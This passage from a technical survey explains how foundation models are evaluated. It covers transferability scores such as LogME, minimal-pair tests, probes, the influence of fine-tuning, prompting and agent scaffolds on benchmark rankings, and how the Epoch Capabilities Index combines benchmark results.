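Nguyen and colleagues built 200 tasks from CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and found correlations above 0.94 between LEEP and accuracy after adaptation. But the tasks had between 2 and 100 classes, and a task with more classes tends to have both a lower LEEP and a lower accuracy, which inflates the correlation. When the number of classes was fixed and each class had only 30 or 50 examples, the correlations were between 0.34 and 0.80. LEEP also predicted well which of nine models would do best when only the final classifier was retrained, but neither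 LEEP nor competing measures predicted well which would do best after full fine-tuning.

LEEP requires a model that already outputs labels, which rules out most foundation models. You, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *LogME*, removed this restriction by working from the representations alone. Let $F$ be the representations of the labelled examples, $y$ their labels and $w$ the weights of a linear classifier:

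$$\text{LogME} = \max_{\alpha,\beta}\;\frac{1}{n}\ln\int p(w\mid\alpha)\;p(y\mid F,w,\beta)\;dw$$

Here $\alpha$ controls how large the classifier's weights are likely to be, and $\beta$ how closely the labels should follow its output. The integral averages over all possible classifiers instead of choosing the best one. Representations therefore score higher if many classifiers fit the labels reasonably well than if only one finely tuned classifier does, since that fit is probably due to chance. You et al. applied LogME to 22 models and 17 tasks in vision and language, and report that it was up to 3,000 times faster than fine-tuning.

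LEEP and LogME use little compute to predict an extrinsic result. They are not intrinsic measures, even though they don't adapt the model, because each needs labelled data from a particular task and its score depends on both the model and the task. The same model can therefore rank first on flowers and last on satellite photographs.

Their record as forecasts is also weaker than it first appeared. *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (Singh, Hess and Vanschoren, 2025) re-examined the usual test, in which a measure ranks 11 vision models on several datasets. LogME, the best measure, had an average weighted tau of 0.57, while a fixed ranking used for every dataset, roughly from largest model to smallest, had 0.91. The largest model came first on eight of the ten datasets, so a measure could do well just by detecting size. After Singh and colleagues removed the four largest members of the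 two dominant families, every measure fell below 0.6 on all but two datasets.

*Analysis of Transferability Estimation Metrics for Surgical Phase Recognition* (2025) reports a rank correlation (tau) of about 0.83 between LogME scores and model performance on two sets of surgical video, while TransRate, another transferability estimate, tended to rank the better models lower.

### Minimal pairs

A more specific direct test of language models checks for one piece of knowledge at a time. It uses a minimal pair, which is two sentences that differ in a single feature. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) gives the example "Craig explored that grocery store" and "Craig explored that grocery stores". The tester counts the model as correct if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

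The two sentences begin with the same four words. A next-token model gives those words the same probabilities in both, so they cancel, and the comparison depends on the last word and the punctuation after it. If the model gives "store" a probability of 2% and "stores" 0.1%, the last word raises the grammatical sentence's log probability above the other's by ln 20, or about 3 nats.

*BLiMP* (2019) applies this method to 67 types of contrast in English grammar, with 1,000 pairs for each. Linguists wrote templates, a program generated sentences from them, and human judges checked the labels. Chinese and German have similar collections. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) notes that the main advantage is not having to train a classifier, as earlier tests of grammatical judgement required. It also criticises the templates for producing implausible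 sentences that are too similar.

BLiMP avoids much of the problem of incompatible objectives because it compares sentences within one model. A next-token model and a masked model score sentences on different scales, but the tester can still compare the share of pairs each gets right. The details of scoring still matter for masked models, as Kauf and Ivanova found, and for next-token models. Suppose the grammatical sentence has a total loss of 20 nats over six tokens and the ungrammatical one 22 nats over seven, because the tokeniser splits its last word. The model is right by total probability but wrong by loss per token, the scoring rule in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, because 22/7 is less than 20/6.

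### What a probe measures

Minimal pairs work only for models that assign probabilities to text. Testers use probes for other models, and for properties that don't show up in a choice between sentences.

A probe's accuracy depends on both the model and the probe. If a model represents cats at two opposite corners of a square and dogs at the other two, no straight line separates them, but a curve can. A successful probe shows that a classifier of its kind can read the property, but if a probe fails, a different classifier might still succeed. Kakati refitted the readouts in several ways, including two nonlinear ones, and the decline appeared each time. Kakati concluded only that the factors had become harder to read, because some untried readout might recover them.

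Testers also need a baseline. If a probe identifies an object's shape with 80% accuracy in a trained model and 75% in the same network with random weights, pretraining added only five percentage points. Even a large gain over the baseline doesn't show that the model uses the property when it makes predictions, because the probe, unlike the model, was trained to find it.

The choice of probe can even make a measure look better than it is. Arputharaj and colleagues found that the condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, had a correlation of 0.33 with accuracy on CIFAR-100 when they fitted a linear classifier by least squares. The correlation was 0.04 when they classified each image by its nearest neighbour instead. They attribute most of the original correlation to the numerical sensitivity of least squares to the condition number.

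### Predictive validity

Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging an intrinsic measure by its predictive validity. This requires choosing the downstream outcomes the measure should predict, and its validity is limited to those outcomes.

Most studies of RankMe and LiDAR used image classification with a linear probe. *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning* (2025) found that performance on dense tasks, which require a prediction for each part of an image, got worse as pretraining continued, even though classification generally improved. Suppose classification accuracy goes from 60 to 65 to 70 over three saved versions of a model, while a dense-task score goes from 40 to 38 to 35. A measure that rises with each version would have a rank correlation of 1 with classification accuracy and −1 with the dense-task score.

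The adaptation method can reverse a result in the same way. *Lorentz symmetry in self-supervised representation learning* (2026) reports that one pretraining method beat a rival under a linear probe but lost to it after full fine-tuning. A measure that ranked the two correctly for one of these uses would therefore rank them wrongly for the other.

A direct measure should also predict downstream performance better than the loss does, or there is little reason to use it. *Towards Early Prediction of Self-Supervised Speech Model Performance* (2025) notes that the study that adapted RankMe to speech models reported how well RankMe correlates with downstream performance but not how well the pretraining loss does. The loss should be easy to beat for joint-embedding models, where it has usually been a poor guide, but hard to beat for next-token models, where Huang and colleagues found that it tracks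 benchmark scores closely.

Human judges' agreement with BLiMP's labels is evidence that the benchmark tests English grammar, but not that a model with a higher score will write better reports. That evidence is enough for a linguist studying what models learn, but not for a company choosing a model.

### In-context learning

Predictive validity is also limited to outcomes that people already know how to measure. Ordinary task-based evaluation fixes the adaptation method in advance, typically fine-tuning on labelled data. In-context learning was a new method of adaptation, which OpenAI's researchers found by working with GPT-3 directly. A benchmark of fine-tuned models could have ranked GPT-3 correctly on every task without showing that a few examples in the prompt were enough to adapt it.

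The measures in this section would probably have missed in-context learning too. RankMe reduces a model to one number, LogME assumes a linear classifier, and BLiMP covers only contrasts that linguists chose beforehand. Before GPT-3, nobody could have shown that a test of in-context learning had predictive validity, because no applications depended on the ability. Once researchers knew about it, they could easily measure it by putting solved examples in the prompt and counting the correct answers on ordinary tasks. The example therefore supports exploring models directly more than it supports any particular intrinsic score. Bommasani and colleagues drew a similar conclusion and called for new methods that would give this exploration some structure or suggest properties for later, more rigorous tests.

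## Extrinsic evaluation and the effect of the adaptation method

Extrinsic results are easier to justify than intrinsic ones because they come from tasks that people want done. But each score depends on both the model and the adaptation method, so a better score may come from a difference in either.

### The attribution problem

Suppose a tester measures the accuracy of two models on one task, using two methods:

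| | Prompting | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 80 |
| Model B | 62 | 86 |

Model A scores 8 points higher than model B with prompting, but 6 points lower with fine-tuning, so which model is better depends on the adaptation method. A company that can only send text to the model should pick A, and a company with labelled data and access to the weights should pick B.

Suppose B's developer fine-tunes it, reports a score of 86, and compares this with A's published prompting score of 70. Fine-tuning A adds 10 points, and then replacing it with B adds 6. If B replaces A first, the score falls by 8 points, and fine-tuning then adds 24. The change of model therefore accounts for either plus 6 or minus 8 points of the 16-point gap, depending on the order.

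Averaging over the adaptation methods doesn't show which model is better. A averages 75 and B averages 74, but fine-tuning adds 24 points to B and only 10 to A, a difference in gains that statisticians call an interaction. If B had scored 62 and 72, both models would have gained 10 points and A would have been better with either method. One method is enough to rank models only when the interaction is small compared with the difference between the models.

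Each column of the table also covers many methods. In an example from Bommasani and colleagues, GPT-3 classifies a film review by completing a sentence about it. The model's accuracy changes when the sentence describes the writer's own overall feeling instead of a woman's sentiment towards the film.

### Training objectives compared by downstream tasks

Test losses from different objectives are hard to compare, so researchers often train a model with each objective and compare the models on downstream tasks. In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) trained three model designs with two objectives each, using 168 billion tokens of web text for each of the six models. A causal decoder, such as GPT-3, processes each token using only earlier tokens as context. An encoder-decoder, such as T5, reads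 the whole input in both directions with one half of the network and writes the output with the other. A non-causal decoder uses a single network to read the input in both directions and then write from left to right. One objective was a form of next-token prediction, and the other was span corruption, T5's objective of restoring missing stretches of text.

They tested the models zero-shot, with no solved examples in the prompt, and also after multitask fine-tuning, which is further training on a mixture of many tasks written as prompts. The table gives average accuracy on about 30 tasks for versions saved after 84 billion tokens. Random guessing scores about 33%.

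| Design | Objective | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decoder | Next token | 42.4 | 49.0 |
| Causal decoder | Span corruption | 37.8 | 45.8 |
| Non-causal decoder | Next token | 42.2 | 46.3 |
| Non-causal decoder | Span corruption | 37.7 | 49.0 |
| Encoder-decoder | Next token | 39.6 | 43.2 |
| Encoder-decoder | Span corruption | 34.6 | 49.0 |

Before fine-tuning, next-token prediction scored higher than span corruption in all three designs. After fine-tuning, span corruption scored higher in the non-causal decoder and the encoder-decoder, but not in the causal decoder. The encoder-decoder trained by span corruption went from last place, barely above guessing, to joint first. On another set of 11 tasks, after training on the full 168 billion tokens and fine-tuning, this model scored 60.6, compared with 51.4 for the causal decoder trained on next-token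 prediction.

The prompts for the 30 tasks may have exaggerated the reversal, because GPT-3's developers had tuned many of them by hand, so they suited next-token models that had not yet been fine-tuned. The encoder-decoders also had 11 billion weights and the decoders 4.8 billion, because Wang and colleagues matched the designs by training computation. Size can't explain the reversal within a single design, however, since both versions of each design had the same number of weights. OLMo-1B showed the same kind of reversal, as its overtrained version was better than an earlier version as a base model but worse after fine-tuning.

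### Image models

Similar reversals occur in vision. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021) introduced a method, MAE, that hides 75% of the patches of an image and trains a model to fill in the missing pixels. The paper compares it with MoCo v3, a contrastive method, using a network of about 300 million weights and accuracy on ImageNet:

| | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
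| MAE | 75.8 | 85.9 |
| MoCo v3 | 77.6 | 84.1 |

Each method leads by 1.8 points on one of the two tests. To find where the lead changes, the researchers fine-tuned the last few of the network's 24 blocks (groups of layers) and froze the rest. MAE led with just one block tuned, and its lead was 2.6 points with four. Tuning one block raised an MAE model's accuracy from 73.5% to 81.0%. The researchers conclude that MAE learns strong features that a linear classifier can't use well, and that the two tests are largely uncorrelated.

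The choice of test can also mislead developers about how to build a model. MAE uses a small extra network, the decoder, to reconstruct the pixels during pretraining. Deepening the decoder from one block to eight raised linear-probe accuracy from 65.5% to 73.5%, but it raised fine-tuned accuracy only from 84.8% to 84.9%. A team that used linear probes would consider the deeper decoder essential, while one that used fine-tuning would probably choose the shallow decoder, which cut the training time from 15.4 hours to 11.6.

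The extent of the disagreement depends on model size. In figures collected in *Stare at What You See* (2022) for a smaller network of 86 million weights, MoCo v3 led MAE by 76.7 to 68.0 under a linear probe, but MAE was slightly ahead after fine-tuning, by 83.6 to 83.2. The best adaptation method for a single model can also change with the amount of labelled data. *Masked Siamese Networks for Label-Efficient Learning* (2022) reports that fine-tuning the last block usually helps MAE, but that the largest MAE model overfitted badly with very few labelled images, so testers had to go back to a linear classifier.

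### Encoders and decoders trained on the same data

Most comparisons of encoders, such as BERT, with decoders, such as GPT-2, involve models that also differ in size, data and training recipe. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) removed these differences by training encoders and decoders in matched pairs, with 17 million to 1 billion weights and up to 2 trillion training tokens. The two models in a pair were built and trained in nearly the same way, except that the encoder read in both directions and learned to predict masked tokens, while the decoder read left to right and learned to predict the next token.

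After fine-tuning on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, an encoder with 150 million weights scored 89.2 and a decoder with 400 million scored 88.2. On a group of ten tasks suited to text generation, decoders were ahead on average, and a 400-million-weight decoder beat an encoder with 1 billion. There were some exceptions, such as ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where the 400-million-weight encoder scored 35.6 and the decoder 33.6.

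These results do not separate the effect of the task from the effect of the adaptation method. Weller and colleagues fine-tuned the models for MNLI but gave them no task training for the generation tests, where the encoders had to write by filling in blanks at the end of the text. Part of the decoders' lead could come from testing encoders in a way their pretraining did not prepare them for.

The difference remained after Weller and colleagues pretrained each finished model on another 50 billion tokens with the objective of its encoder or decoder counterpart. The largest encoder, once converted, scored 37.0 on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, while the original decoder scored 27.0. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the converted encoder scored 18.9 and the decoder 32.0. The ranking of these two models therefore depends on the benchmark.

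Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, addressed the same question with 38 models trained on up to 100 billion tokens or somewhat more. To compare them fairly, they tried six learning rates on each dataset and repeated every run with five random seeds, for over 15,000 runs. Masked prediction was generally better for classifying texts and answering questions, but next-token prediction led on those tasks until about step 10,000 of 42,000, and on document search until about step 20,000. For labelling individual words, for example as names, next-token prediction matched or beat masked prediction throughout training.

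Models trained on next-token prediction were also less sensitive to the learning rate in fine-tuning, so a single guess at the rate is more likely to work well. A team that tries only one rate may therefore favour next-token prediction, while a team that tries six may favour masked prediction.

The two studies disagree about whether to convert a decoder into an encoder. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that a next-token model given further masked training beat a masked model given the same amount. Weller and colleagues found that converted decoders still lagged behind models trained as encoders from the start. They suspect that 100 billion tokens is too little to show the strength of masked prediction, which learns more slowly at first because it computes its loss on only a fraction of the tokens in each text. Work on mixing the two objectives continues in *A Causal Language Modeling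 Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026), which describes switching existing English and French encoders to next-token prediction for a while and then back to masked prediction.

Small decisions in fine-tuning can also handicap one kind of model. A developer who fine-tunes a decoder to classify texts can keep its left-to-right reading or let it read in both directions. *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that Google's Gemma 2 models did better on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, when they read in both directions, although they were pretrained to read only left to right. When they read left to right, classifying from the last token's representation worked much better, since only that representation draws on the whole text. Wang and colleagues also switched from left-to-right to bidirectional reading,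 during multitask fine-tuning, and found no meaningful change, so the better setting in one study may not be better in another.

### Accounting for resources

Bommasani and colleagues proposed that extrinsic evaluation should report the resources used in adaptation: the data used to adapt the model, the data used to choose the adaptation method, and the access to the model that the method requires. A score alone describes one finished system, but reporting the resources too lets readers see which adaptation method makes the best use of them, which no intrinsic evaluation can show.

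Most benchmarks fix the amount of adaptation data, but researchers have often not counted the data used to choose the adaptation method. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, showed how much this matters. In earlier studies of in-context learning, researchers had usually chosen the wording of the prompt by testing several versions on many additional labelled examples. If they used 1,000 labelled examples to choose a prompt that contains five others, the result depends on all 1,005. Perez and colleagues call this tuned few-shot learning, and suggest comparing it with ordinary supervised training on all 1,005. In true few-shot learning, the tester has only the five examples.

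One study tested nine models, including GPT-3, on 41 kinds of factual question, such as where a person was born, with about 12 candidate prompts for each. The researchers chose prompts by cross-validation on only five examples, putting four in the prompt, checking how well the model predicted the fifth, and repeating this until each example had been the test once. The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones, which they identified using held-out data. For most model sizes, cross-validation beat a random choice only about 56% of the time.

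Unequal tuning can also reverse how models rank. Smaller models with prompts chosen on held-out data often beat larger models whose prompts came from true few-shot selection. The largest GPT-3 model was especially hard to tune. Cross-validation found its best prompt only 21% of the time, compared with 9% by chance, and in about 5% of cases the chosen prompt performed roughly 40% worse than an average prompt.

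The scores that matter to a user depend on their access to the model. If model B in the example above is available only through an interface that accepts text, its score of 86 is relevant only to its developer. Outside users have to compare the scores of 62 and 70. A table that lists both kinds of result should therefore state which ones require access to the model's weights.

Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, wanted evaluators to count pretraining resources as well. T5 scored more than 20 points above BERT on SuperGLUE, but both are transformers with similar objectives, and T5 trained on about 130 billion words, compared with BERT's 3.3 billion. Linzen argued that a leaderboard that ignores this difference compares mixtures of design, data and computing power. Such a leaderboard may satisfy an engineer choosing a finished model,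 but it is a poor guide to which design learns most from a given amount of text. Linzen proposed standard pretraining collections, with separate rankings for smaller subsets, including some under 100 million words, more than a person is likely to hear or read before adulthood.

Bommasani and colleagues considered the proposal sound in principle but doubted that it would be feasible, since training a foundation model is expensive and companies have commercial reasons to use different resources. They suggested also counting adaptation resources, which more people could do. Weller and colleagues could hold the pretraining data constant because they trained both models of each pair themselves. Nobody outside the companies can do this for GPT or Claude.

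### One protocol, best effort or several budgets

The simplest remedy is to adapt every model in the same way. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* describes HELM, which tested 30 models on the same tasks with the same prompts, each containing five solved examples. Before HELM, developers had tested each model on an average of only 17.9% of HELM's core tasks, often in incompatible ways. For HellaSwag, for instance, T5's published result came from fine-tuning and GPT-3's from prompting. HELM's designers wrote simple prompts to encourage models that respond to ordinary language without special wording.

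Testing every model with the same adaptation method shows which does best with that method, but it is unfair to models that work better with another. Meta's 175-billion-parameter OPT model scored 79.1% on HellaSwag when each possible ending was scored in its own prompt, with no solved examples. It scored 30.2%, little better than guessing among four options, when the endings were listed together as a multiple-choice question after five solved examples. The best format also differed between models, so any single choice favours some of them. "Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" (HELM) describes this as a fundamental challenge for fair standardisation.

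Giving every model the same prompts doesn't make the adaptation equal either. HELM tested base models alongside models that their developers had trained to follow instructions. One of the instruction-trained models, a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic, was among the three most accurate, although another model in the test was ten times its size. Because post-training differed between models, HELM's scores can't be read as a ranking of base models.

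Testers can reduce their dependence on one prompt by averaging over several. HELM uses three sets of solved examples for each question. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) reports that picking one set at random for each question gives more reliable results for the same amount of computation, because testers can use more questions. This averages out the choice of examples but does not vary the prompt format. *Catwalk* (2023) describes software from the Allen Institute for AI that runs several kinds of prompting as well as fine-tuning, and accepts encoders.

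Another approach is to adapt each model with whatever method suits it best. In the two-by-two example, this gives 86 for B and 80 for A. This best-effort approach shows what skilled people have achieved with a model so far. It favours models that more people have worked on, especially those whose developers run the tests themselves. A new model may score low just because nobody has yet found the right settings.

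Best-effort scores also partly reflect luck if teams choose their settings on the same questions they report. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good prompts, and chance shifts each score with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the best of the 20 scores is about 1.9 points above the true level. The best of two scores is only about 0.6 points above it, so the model of a team that tries two prompts looks 1.3 points worse even if the models are equally good. Choosing the settings on separate data removes this advantage, but that data then counts as an adaptation resource.

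The remaining option is to report results at several budgets, such as 10, 100 and 1,000 labelled examples, so that readers can look up the one closest to their own. *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence* (2019) made an early attempt to combine performance across budgets into a single number, using a metric based on online coding. The tester reveals labelled examples in blocks. For each block, the model trains on the earlier blocks and then predicts the new labels. The tester adds up the losses, so a model that learns quickly has a low total.

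Suppose model A's losses on four successive blocks are 0.60, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.25, and model B's are 0.60, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10. A has the lower total after three blocks (1.30 against 1.40), but B has the lower total after four (1.50 against 1.55). Which model has the lower total depends on where the tester stops, so the full series of losses is more informative than the total.

Reporting results across budgets shows which model is best for a user with given resources, but it takes more runs. The extra computing can be small compared with pretraining. In Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' study, fine-tuning and testing took about 9,000 of the 110,000 processor hours. The results are still unfair if the tester leaves out budgets at which a model does well, or uses one adaptation method throughout when the models need different ones. Labels, processor hours and access to weights have no common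 unit, so when one model needs more labels and another needs more computing, someone has to decide which takes fewer resources to adapt.

### Tools and agent scaffolds

Current models often work as agents, which take many steps to finish a task and use tools such as a web browser or a command line. The program around the model is called the scaffold, or harness. It controls what the model reads at each step, runs the commands the model writes, retries after errors, summarises long histories and determines when to stop. The scaffold is part of adaptation in the broad sense because it turns a model into a working system, even though it does not change the model's weights.

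Scaffolds can change scores greatly. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing and extending software, with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. On a smaller version of a related benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard recorded differences between scaffolds of up to nearly 48 points for a single model. By comparison, papers often present a gain of 2 to 4 points as a meaningful advance in the model.

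*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives a more moderate picture, based on other published results. With the mini-SWE-agent scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% and Opus 4.5 scored 76.8%. Changing the scaffold made much less difference, as Opus 4.5 scored 77.6% with the open-source OpenHands and 80.9% in Anthropic's own report. The survey attributes developers' remaining advantage of 2 to 4 points to choices such as prompt design, selecting among several candidate answers, and using more computation. Even here, a reader who compares one company's own score with an outsider's test of another company's model could mistake those 2 to 4 points for a difference between the models.

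Selecting among candidates is a form of best-of-N sampling, so more computation can raise the score without any change to the model. A model that solves a task in 40% of attempts reaches 78% with three independent attempts, if the scaffold can recognise a correct one. Reasoning effort, which many models let the user set, raises the same issue, because a model may score higher by writing more before it answers. Each developer decides how much computation its highest setting allows, so running every model at that setting doesn't make the comparison equal.

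Reinforcement learning makes models more dependent on the tools they train with. Verma's model had to learn the exact format for calling a search engine before training could improve it. A model trained to call tools in one format may do worse in a scaffold that expects another, which may explain some of the gain Opus 4.5 gets from Claude Code.

Some of the measured differences between scaffolds are noise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test of three models on 15 customer-service tasks from τ-bench in which only the scaffold changed. GPT-4o's success rate varied from 0.400 to 0.667, a difference of four tasks. But when one test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 was repeated with nothing changed, its success rate rose from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks. With 15 tasks and a true success rate of 70%, chance alone gives a standard error of about 0.12.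 However, all three models did worst with ReAct, a scaffold that alternates written reasoning with actions.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a more controlled test on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, and registered predictions beforehand. Changing the scaffold shifted a single model's accuracy by as much as 28 points, well above the predicted minimum of 10. Starace also predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder questions. On those questions, a scaffold with several cooperating agents beat ReAct for Anthropic's models but not for other companies'. This interaction resembles the one in the two-by-two table, and it may persist as models improve.

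How much the scaffold changes the ranking of models also depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how well different scaffolds agree when they rank the same models on the same tasks, where 1 is perfect agreement. The estimate was 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard and 0.151 for Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites. The estimates are very uncertain, but the 95% interval for Online Mind2Web (0.004 to 0.577) doesn't overlap with the one for CORE-Bench Hard, which starts at 0.631. A scaffold may also change which tasks a model solves while barely changing its average score.

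In other cases the scaffold mainly affects how many tokens a model uses. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tests three open models in three scaffolds on all 642 of its tasks. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, while GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in all three. Scaffolds also caused errors unrelated to the models. In 13 runs, the agent rebuilt software with a different version of a program than the grader used, and the grader crashed.

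For comparing the underlying models, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends testing them in several scaffolds and reporting how much the conclusions change. Someone buying a finished agent can treat the scaffold as part of the product. For a customer who plans to use Claude Code, the relevant figures for Opus 4.5 are the 55.4% score and the cost per solved task.

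## Combining many task results into one score

Averaging results over many tasks makes a model's score depend less on how somebody adapted it to any one task, because errors that vary independently from task to task tend to cancel. For example, if the choice of prompt shifts each score independently with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average over 25 tasks has a standard error of only 1 point. But averaging can't remove effects that the tasks share, such as the benefit of a well-tuned fine-tuning recipe, so the average still measures a model together with its adaptation method.

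### Meta-benchmarks

A meta-benchmark is a collection of benchmarks with a rule for combining their results into one score. SuperGLUE, which Alex Wang and colleagues released in 2019, uses the unweighted average of the results on eight language tasks. Each question in a smaller task therefore has more effect on the score. COPA, which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event, has 500 test questions, while the reading task ReCoRD has about 10,000, so one COPA answer counts roughly 20 times as much as one ReCoRD answer.

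The Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB), by Xiaohua Zhai and colleagues (2019), did the same for image models with 19 tasks. Some use ordinary photographs, some use specialised images such as medical scans, and some involve the layout of a scene, such as counting its objects. Every model gets 1,000 labelled examples per task, which fixes one of the resources that adaptation uses. The designers said the average was meant to estimate expected performance on a task drawn from a wide distribution of tasks that people can solve by looking. The 19 tasks are only loosely a sample from that distribution, because the designers picked them by judgement, so a standard error calculated from them doesn't show how the model would do on the tasks left out.

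Both scores also require every model to be tested on every task, because an average over one set of tasks can't be compared with an average over another. Developers seldom do this themselves, as the incomplete results from before HELM showed.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Kaplan used in Anthropic's comparison of loss with capability, deals with the missing results by estimating how hard each benchmark is. It combined 41 benchmarks in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Google DeepMind funded and some of its researchers co-wrote. It adapts item response theory, a technique for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI also compares the method to chess, where both players and puzzles have ratings.

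Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model $m$ one number, its capability $C_m$. Each benchmark $b$ gets two, a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score, between 0 and 1, is

$$\text{performance}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Raising the score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

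Suppose that benchmarks X and Y both have a slope of 0.1, and that model P took only X and scored 73%, while model Q took only Y and scored 38%. These results can be compared through a third model, R, which took both and scored 73% on X and 27% on Y. Since R has only one capability in the formula, the difference between its scores must come from the benchmarks, which means Y is 20 points harder than X. P's capability is 10 points above the difficulty of X. Q's capability is 5 points below the difficulty of Y, and therefore 15 points above the difficulty of X. Q is thus rated 5 points more capable than P, even though its score was about half of P's.

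The fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, using every available result. Real scores scatter around the curve, so the model includes a separate amount of noise for each benchmark, which shrinks as the expected score nears 0 or 100%. The Bayesian method starts from very broad assumptions about the values and produces a large set of plausible combinations. Epoch AI rescales each combination so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model's published score is its average over the combinations, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The two reference models have no interval because the scale defines their scores.

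Only models with at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% qualify, but they keep all their scores, including perfect ones. The noise formula can't handle a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch replaces it with 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objected to this step within weeks of the new method's release.

A rough calculation shows how such sensitivity can arise when a model answers everything correctly on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and a noise level of 0.1. One possible capability value predicts a score of 95%, and another, about 16 points higher, predicts 99%. If the perfect score enters the fit as 99.9%, the result favours the higher value by about 9 to 1. If it enters as 99%, the two are about equally likely. Results on other benchmarks would usually show which value is more likely, but strong models have perfect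 scores on many of the older ones.

### Current scores and their uncertainty

Epoch's published intervals for individual models come from its data of 1 September 2026, before the switch to the Bayesian method. It obtained them by refitting the index to resampled results. Epoch AI gives these figures, among others:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
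| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 154.7 to 159.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 96.0 | 85.6 to 103.4 |

The top four models score within 1.4 points of one another, and each interval is about 6 points wide, so the data don't establish an order among them. All four clearly score higher than LLaMA-7B.

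Scores have since risen, and by November Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, ahead of GPT-6 Astra on 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The new method also allows direct comparisons between models. It gives a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

The probability that one model is more capable than another depends partly on how the errors in their scores are correlated, so checking whether their intervals overlap isn't enough to find it. Suppose two models are 2 points apart and each score has a standard error of 2. If the errors were independent, the probability that the higher-scoring model is more capable would be about 76%. But models that took the same benchmarks share errors, since a mistake about a benchmark's difficulty moves both scores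 the same way. With a correlation of 0.9 between the errors, the probability is about 99%.

Scores also change after publication, because each new result changes the whole fit. In Epoch AI's data from around the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0, but by September 2026 GPT-5.2 led by 153.3 to 153.1. GPT-6 Astra had 166 when Lee first broke down its score in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and 169 in November. The change of method moved the stronger models by only about one point on average, so new results probably account for some of that rise.

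### The companies' own versions

Anthropic's index is built on Epoch's code. A third-party reference page titled *Epoch AI* describes the index as covering about 300 models, most of them from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones. This is like having only model R in the example above, where one odd result from R would shift the estimated difficulty of every internal benchmark. The page concludes that Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

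For the older models in Kaplan's comparison, however, the two sets of scores are close:

| Model | Epoch's index | Anthropic's version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 128.8 to 129.4 (three versions) | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 137.6 | 137 |
| o1 | 142.7 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 149 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 134.3 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | 140 |

(Epoch lists Claude 3.6 Sonnet as the October 2024 version of 3.5.) No pair differs by more than about 2.5 points, which is less than the uncertainty in most of Epoch's scores. Part of this agreement is expected, because both versions use much of the same public data on these models. The agreement gives little assurance about the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models, which presumably depend much more on the internal benchmarks. OpenAI also has a version, the "OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index". *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists it among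 the contents of OpenAI's latest safety documentation.

### The rule for combining scores

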